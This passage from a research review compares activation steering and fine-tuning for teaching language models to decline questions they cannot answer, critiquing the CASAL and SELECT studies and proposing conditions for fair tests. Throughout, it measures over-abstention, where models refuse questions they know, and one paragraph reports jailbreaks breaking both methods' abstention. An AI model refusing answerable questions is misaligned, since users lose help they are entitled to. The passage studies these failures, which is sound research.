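Yang and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still do other tasks. CASAL changed accuracy by at most half a point on the exam questions of MMLU (68.0% before and after), the math problems of GSM8K (77.5% to 77.0%) and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (33.3% to 33.2%). SFT lost about 2 points on GSM8K, and DPO lost about 2 points on GPQA. On MT-Bench, which rates coherence in multi-turn conversations, CASAL scored 7.57, compared with 7.38 for the original model.

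The exam, math and science tests help check for over-abstention. A model that had learned to decline whatever looks unfamiliar would have lost accuracy on math, where it has to write out an answer, just as the R-Tuning models lost accuracy on exam questions. The tests don't show whether CASAL makes a model decline math or science problems it can't solve, because abstaining earns no credit.

The efficiency claims are less certain than they sound. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Yang and colleagues describe CASAL as about 20 times more data-efficient and 30 times more compute-efficient than SFT and DPO with LoRA. The data-efficiency figure comes from hallucination rates, on which CASAL with 640 training examples matched or beat SFT and DPO with 12,800. A model that refuses everything would also have a low hallucination rate, so a comparison at equal over-abstention would be more convincing.

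The figure of 30 covers only the last stage of training. CASAL trains about 1% of the model's weights and skips the other layers, so this stage takes about 1% of the computation of full fine-tuning, compared with about a third for LoRA. But CASAL first has to run every question through the model up to layer 16 to record its activations. If *N* is the number of weights in the layers, a pass through half of the network takes about *N* operations per token, and three rounds of CASAL training add about 0.18*N*. Three rounds of LoRA take about 6*N*, so CASAL takes about a fifth of the computation, not counting the search for a layer. These totals also leave out the ten sampled answers, which all the methods need.

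Both methods need little compute for a model of this size. CASAL training took two to five minutes on one GPU. Its more important practical advantage may be that developers can use it with few labeled questions.

Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to two other kinds of model. One was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images and was trained and tested on pictures of dishes from around the world. Its hallucination rate fell from 72.4% to 33.3%, but its refusals of known questions rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. Accuracy on known questions also rose, from 76.7% to 90.4%. Accuracy and refusals add up to more than 100%, so many responses must again have counted as both correct answers and refusals. Yang and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved and don't discuss the extra refusals.

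The other was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and each token uses only a few. CASAL reduced its hallucination rate by 42.9% without changing its accuracy on known questions. Neither experiment tested a new domain.

All the transfer tests use short factual questions with no passage or answer options. Yang and colleagues say they haven't tested reasoning models or long answers. Questions that supply the fact in a passage or rest on a false premise would be a much harder test of what the trained layer has learned.

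### Plain steering

CASAL's results don't show how well its steering vector would transfer if a developer added it at inference instead. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds a difference-in-means vector to the model's activations on every question. Both methods reduced hallucinations on unknown questions, most effectively at layers 10 to 20. On known questions, accuracy with Contrastive Activation Addition fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, while CASAL kept most of its accuracy in the middle layers.

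The text and the figure caption differ on how often the model refused known questions. According to the text, plain steering made it refuse many more of them in the later layers. According to the caption, both methods kept these refusals at about 10% to 15% throughout. If the text is right, the lost accuracy is mostly over-abstention, and a gate or a lower strength might recover some of it. If the caption is right, the model was giving wrong or incoherent answers, like the degenerate responses Itai and colleagues saw when they steered the wrong layers. CASAL's accuracy in the middle layers also differs between the two. It is above 80% in the text and about 70% to 80% in the caption.

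The fall to 10% also comes from a layer that nobody would choose. CASAL itself uses layer 16. A fair comparison would use plain steering at its best layer and strength, but the text doesn't report its accuracy there.

The comparison is also unequal because CASAL learns from the labels to push known questions toward answering, whereas plain steering pushes every question toward abstaining. A gated vector would be a closer match to CASAL, because it also acts on only some questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

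The held-out tables for web questions, the second PopQA group and EntityQA also have no row for plain steering, which would add a vector built on the training questions to the test questions. Other work gives some reason to expect that plain steering would do worse than CASAL. Hao (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that contrastive steering vectors work reliably only on data like that used to build them. Returns diminished beyond about 80 examples per vector, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. But Hao studied steering in general rather than abstention in particular, and a vector built from known and unknown questions might behave differently.

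## A second direct comparison, and what a fair one requires

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) tested steering at inference and fine-tuning on the same questions, which Yang and colleagues did not do in their held-out tests. But Vasisht and colleagues' models had to avoid a chosen topic rather than recognize when they lacked knowledge.

### Declining a harmless topic

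Vasisht and colleagues built the SELECT benchmark from YAGO, a database of things and the relations between them. SELECT contains 394 single concepts, such as rivers, and 156 combined ones, such as drinking alcohol in parks. They chose harmless concepts because safety training could already make a model decline harmful ones.

For each concept, the study tried to make a model decline every question about it. If the concept was rivers, the study measured whether the model declined questions about rivers in general, whether it declined questions about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, and whether it still answered questions about neighboring concepts. Neighboring concepts include siblings, such as oceans, and broader categories, such as water bodies. Declining questions about these is over-abstention. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the test set has 11,820 on single concepts and 3,120 on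 combined ones.

The comparison covers five methods: a plain instruction to decline, an instruction with worked examples and reasoning, gated steering, SFT, and SFT followed by DPO. It includes six models for the two prompting methods, but only the four with open weights (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) for steering and fine-tuning.

The steering method uses two vectors. A concept vector detects whether a question is about the topic, and a hard gate opens if the question's activation is similar enough to that vector at up to three chosen layers. A refusal vector, built from 128 pairs of harmful and harmless questions, then makes the model decline. Vasisht and colleagues adjusted the refusal vector's layers and strength by trial and error until the model declined more than 90% of 40 harmless questions. The refusal vector can therefore make the model decline almost any question,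 so which questions it declines depends almost entirely on the gate.

### Equal on the target, different on narrower concepts

Vasisht and colleagues found that models abstained, on average, on 4 to 19 percentage points more of the target questions with prompting or steering than with the fine-tuning methods. On narrower concepts, abstention fell by 21 to 26 points with prompting or steering, but by only 7 points with SFT.

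The first comparison makes SFT look worse because it includes the weaker results of SFT followed by DPO. The table averages the paper's single-concept results over the four open models. The last column is the share of narrower questions declined minus the share of neighboring questions declined.

| Method | Target declined | Narrower declined | Neighboring declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
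| Instruction | 77.5% | 54.1% | 20.7% | 33.4 |
| Instruction with examples | 92.2% | 71.9% | 33.0% | 38.9 |
| Gated steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 13.6% | 47.1 |
| SFT | 86.7% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 48.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.1% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 31.2 |

Steering and SFT declined questions about the target equally often. SFT declined many more questions about narrower concepts than steering did, but also more than twice as many about neighboring ones. The differences in the last column are almost the same for the two methods, as are the values of *d*′ (about 1.4 for steering and 1.3 for SFT), so the methods separated narrower concepts from neighboring ones about equally well.

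Vasisht and colleagues conclude that SFT had the best trade-off on single concepts, because the share of narrower questions it declined was within 10 points of the share of neighboring questions it answered. For steering, the gap was 26 points. But a small gap only shows that a model wrongly answers narrower questions about as often as it wrongly declines neighboring ones. A model that declined half of all questions at random would have a gap of zero.

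On combined concepts, this measure gives the opposite result, with steering best and SFT worst. SFT declined 90.4% of narrower questions and 52.3% of neighboring ones, while steering declined 72.8% and 36.3%. The gaps between the two rates are again close, at 38.1 points for SFT and 36.5 for steering.

Some of the over-abstention on combined concepts may come from the scoring. The phrase list that Vasisht and colleagues used to detect abstentions includes "illegal", "not allowed" and "not permitted", which could easily appear in an ordinary answer about drinking in parks. A rule that recognizes answers beginning with a refusal removes some of these errors, and the detector was 93.8% accurate on 934 hand-labeled responses. But the results omit the untreated models, whose scores would show how often the list flags ordinary answers.

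### What each method saw

SFT had more exposure to the narrower concepts than the concept vector did. The SFT data included 20 questions on the target and 20 on narrower concepts, each with eight different refusals, plus 1,600 ordinary responses to questions outside the topic. The concept vector came from 15 questions on the target, 5 on narrower concepts and 20 on other subjects. Vasisht and colleagues set aside a quarter of these 40 questions to choose the gate's layers and threshold, so the vector may have been built from fewer than five questions on narrower concepts.

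SFT's smaller loss on narrower concepts may therefore reflect its training data as much as the method. A fairer test would give both methods the same questions, or leave narrower concepts out of both sets.

The gate also did worse on concepts further below the target. In Llama, abstention under prompting and steering fell by 20 to 60% from concepts one step below the target to those five steps below, while abstention after fine-tuning held steady or rose. When Vasisht and colleagues asked the models directly whether the narrower concepts belonged to the target, wrong answers accounted for only about 35% of the failures, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of them.

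Steering and SFT were both fragile in a small test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. On 30 concepts in Llama, the worst abstention rate over ten jailbreaks was 0.3% for both methods, compared with 67% for the prompt with examples. Jailbreaks are deliberate attacks, so this doesn't show how well the methods would work with an ordinary change of format, such as a list of answer options.

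### Why the results may not apply to missing knowledge

A question about the Nile mentions the Nile, so its wording contains what a method needs to avoid the topic. But whether a model knows the length of a particular tributary depends on the model, and two almost identical questions can have different labels. A gate that detects questions about rivers may therefore be much easier to build than one that detects missing knowledge.

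The two tasks also require different kinds of generalization. Topic avoidance should stop at the edge of the topic, whereas knowledge-based abstention should work on every subject. Abstention that spreads to questions about oceans is a failure in SELECT, but it is desirable in a knowledge test if the model still answers the ones it knows the answers to.

SELECT shows that gated steering and SFT can differ greatly on each rate while separating the questions about equally well. It also adds evidence for a shared refusal component, since a vector built from harmful requests made the models decline questions about harmless topics.

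### Other comparisons

No other published study appears to test both steering and fine-tuning on knowledge-based abstention, although a fine-tuning paper could include a steering baseline in an appendix. Hasanov and colleagues compared their steering method with prompts, confidence thresholds and two simpler interventions, but not with fine-tuning.

Some fine-tuning papers treat poor transfer as an established fact. According to *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, supervised training makes models memorize refusal patterns, so they decline to answer too often and generalize poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues for the claim that abstention training struggles to generalize across domains. Both statements summarize earlier work rather than report new tests, and neither shows that steering would transfer better.

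The closest comparison concerns hallucination rather than abstention. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares adding a vector at inference with adding one during fine-tuning (preventative steering). Fine-tuning on new facts had made the model hallucinate more, and the researchers increased the strength of each method until hallucinations returned to their original level. Accuracy on the new facts was then 37% with steering at inference and 79% with preventative steering. Because the hallucination levels were equal, the accuracy difference is easy to interpret. A comparison of abstention methods could use the same design.

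### Five conditions for a fair test

A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning on new domains would meet five conditions:

1. Both methods start from the same model and the same labeled questions.
2. Researchers put equal effort into tuning each method.
3. They set the test domains aside before any tuning.
4. They compare the methods at equal over-abstention.
5. They score every response with the same rule.

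For the first condition, the labels should come from the untreated model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the initial model answers them correctly, then tests whether the trained model still answers the known ones and declines the unknown ones. Relabeling the questions after training could hide damage, because a question whose answer the model had forgotten would be labeled unknown, and declining it would count as a success.

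A fair comparison can give steering and SFT different numbers of questions if both draw on the same pool. Hao found that a steering vector gains little from extra examples, so limiting SFT to the small number the vector needs would be unfair. It would also be unfair to give SFT a type of question that the steering method never saw.

Equal tuning is harder to define. Trying 30 combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector requires only running the model, while trying 30 combinations of learning rate and reward for fine-tuning requires 30 training runs. Researchers could equalize either the number of settings tried or the computing time, and they should say which. Hasanov and colleagues tuned their two simpler interventions under the same protocol as their main method, but Yang and colleagues seem to have searched more widely for CASAL's settings than for those of SFT and DPO.

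The third condition covers every choice, including the layer, the strength, the gate's threshold, the share of abstentions in the training data and the reward. The held-out questions should also differ in more than subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what the model has learned about a subject from those that don't. After refusal training on the first group, a model refused only 23.5% of the questions in the second. A test made up only of obscure names could miss this failure.

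### How a ranking can flip

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that abstention fine-tuning can leave a model either too cautious or too willing to answer. A comparison of two methods that doesn't match their over-abstention can therefore favor the one that declines more.

Suppose that on a new subject, a fine-tuned model has a *d*′ of 1.5 and a steered model 1.8. These numbers are invented and could just as well be reversed. We calculate *d*′ as in the CASAL comparison, again assuming that the models never guess an unknown answer correctly.

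| Setting | Model | Over-abstention | Abstention (unknown) | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Fine-tuned | 30% | 84% | 16% | 54 |
| Original settings | Steered | 5% | 56% | 44% | 51 |
| Both set to 10% | Fine-tuned | 10% | 59% | 41% | 49 |
| Both set to 10% | Steered | 10% | 70% | 30% | 60 |

At the original settings, the fine-tuned model has a much lower hallucination rate and a slightly better score. But when both models are set to 10% over-abstention, the steered model declines 11 percentage points more of the unknown questions. It would also decline more of them at any other matched over-abstention level, because its *d*′ is higher. The score favors the fine-tuned model at the original settings because it depends on each model's threshold as well as its *d*′.

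Real comparisons are also easier to interpret when the models over-abstain at similar rates. The four models trained in the CASAL study differed widely on EntityQA in their hallucination rates and in how often they refused known questions. On the held-out PopQA group, all four refused 19% to 21% of known questions, and their hallucination rates were also close, at 23% to 25%.

Matching requires a way to adjust each method, which is easy for a steering vector or a gate. With GRPO, a developer has to change the reward for abstaining and retrain the model. It might take less compute to add a fixed number to the trained model's score for the abstention option before it chooses its answer. Hasanov and colleagues used this technique, called logit bias, as one of their simpler interventions. It is straightforward for multiple-choice questions but cruder for open-ended ones, where a model can decline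 in many ways.

It also matters which domain researchers use to equalize over-abstention. Equalizing it on the original domain and then freezing the settings shows how each method would perform when a developer has no labels for the new domain. Equalizing it on the new domain shows how well each method separates known from unknown questions there. A method can do badly on the first test and well on the second, as Lavi and colleagues' thresholds did, so a good study would report both.

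Another option is a measure that doesn't depend on how often the model declines. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that its answer would be wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

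Neither probability is visible in a single response, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation in two passes. They first let the model answer or decline, then repeat the declined questions with an instruction to answer, to see how many the model would have got right.

The test of the Refusal Index used system prompts that made five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A common combined measure is F = 2*c*/(2 − *r*), where *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *r* is the share declined. Between the least and most cautious prompts, F changed by 54% on average and the Refusal Index by only 7%. The 7% understates how much the index changed, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average change was about 18%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was 42%. On average, the index was still much steadier than F.

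The last condition is the easiest to meet. It matters because Che and Li found that two rules can give quite different abstention rates for the same responses. A judge model that isn't told which method produced a response is safer than a phrase list, but researchers should check it against human labels for each method separately.

### Which studies meet the conditions

The table covers the main studies of abstention that steered or trained a model. A dash means the condition doesn't apply because the study tested only one of the two approaches. For those studies, the column on over-abstention shows whether they measured it at all. "Partly" means they measured it in only some tests, or that one has to infer it from lost correct answers.

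| Study | Approach | Same model and questions | Equal tuning | Domain held out | Equal over-abstention | One scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Both | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | No | Yes |
| Vasisht and colleagues | Both | Same model only | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Hasanov and colleagues | Steering | – | – | For math only | Partly | – |
| Itai and colleagues | Steering | – | – | No | Measured | – |
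| Ferrando and colleagues | Steering | – | – | New entities only | Not measured | – |
| Che and Li | Steering | – | – | New entities only | Partly | – |
| Galeone and colleagues | Steering | – | – | New entities only | Measured | – |
| Lavi and colleagues | Steering | – | – | For detection only | Measured | – |
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Steering | – | – | No | Measured | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |
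| Feng and colleagues | Training | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Training | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Training | – | – | Yes | Measured | – |
| Jha and colleagues | Training | – | – | No | Partly | – |

No study in the table compares how a vector added at inference and fine-tuning perform on a held-out domain. Yang and colleagues come closest, but their steering-based method is itself a form of training. The fine-tuning studies have tested transfer to new datasets more often than the steering studies have, which may partly explain why poor transfer is better documented for fine-tuning.

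A test that met all five conditions would be feasible for small models. Training with CASAL is quick, and the judge model used most of the computing time in Itai and colleagues' experiments, so scoring the responses would probably take most of the time here too. Researchers could reduce that time by running the judge only on the settings they need to match over-abstention.
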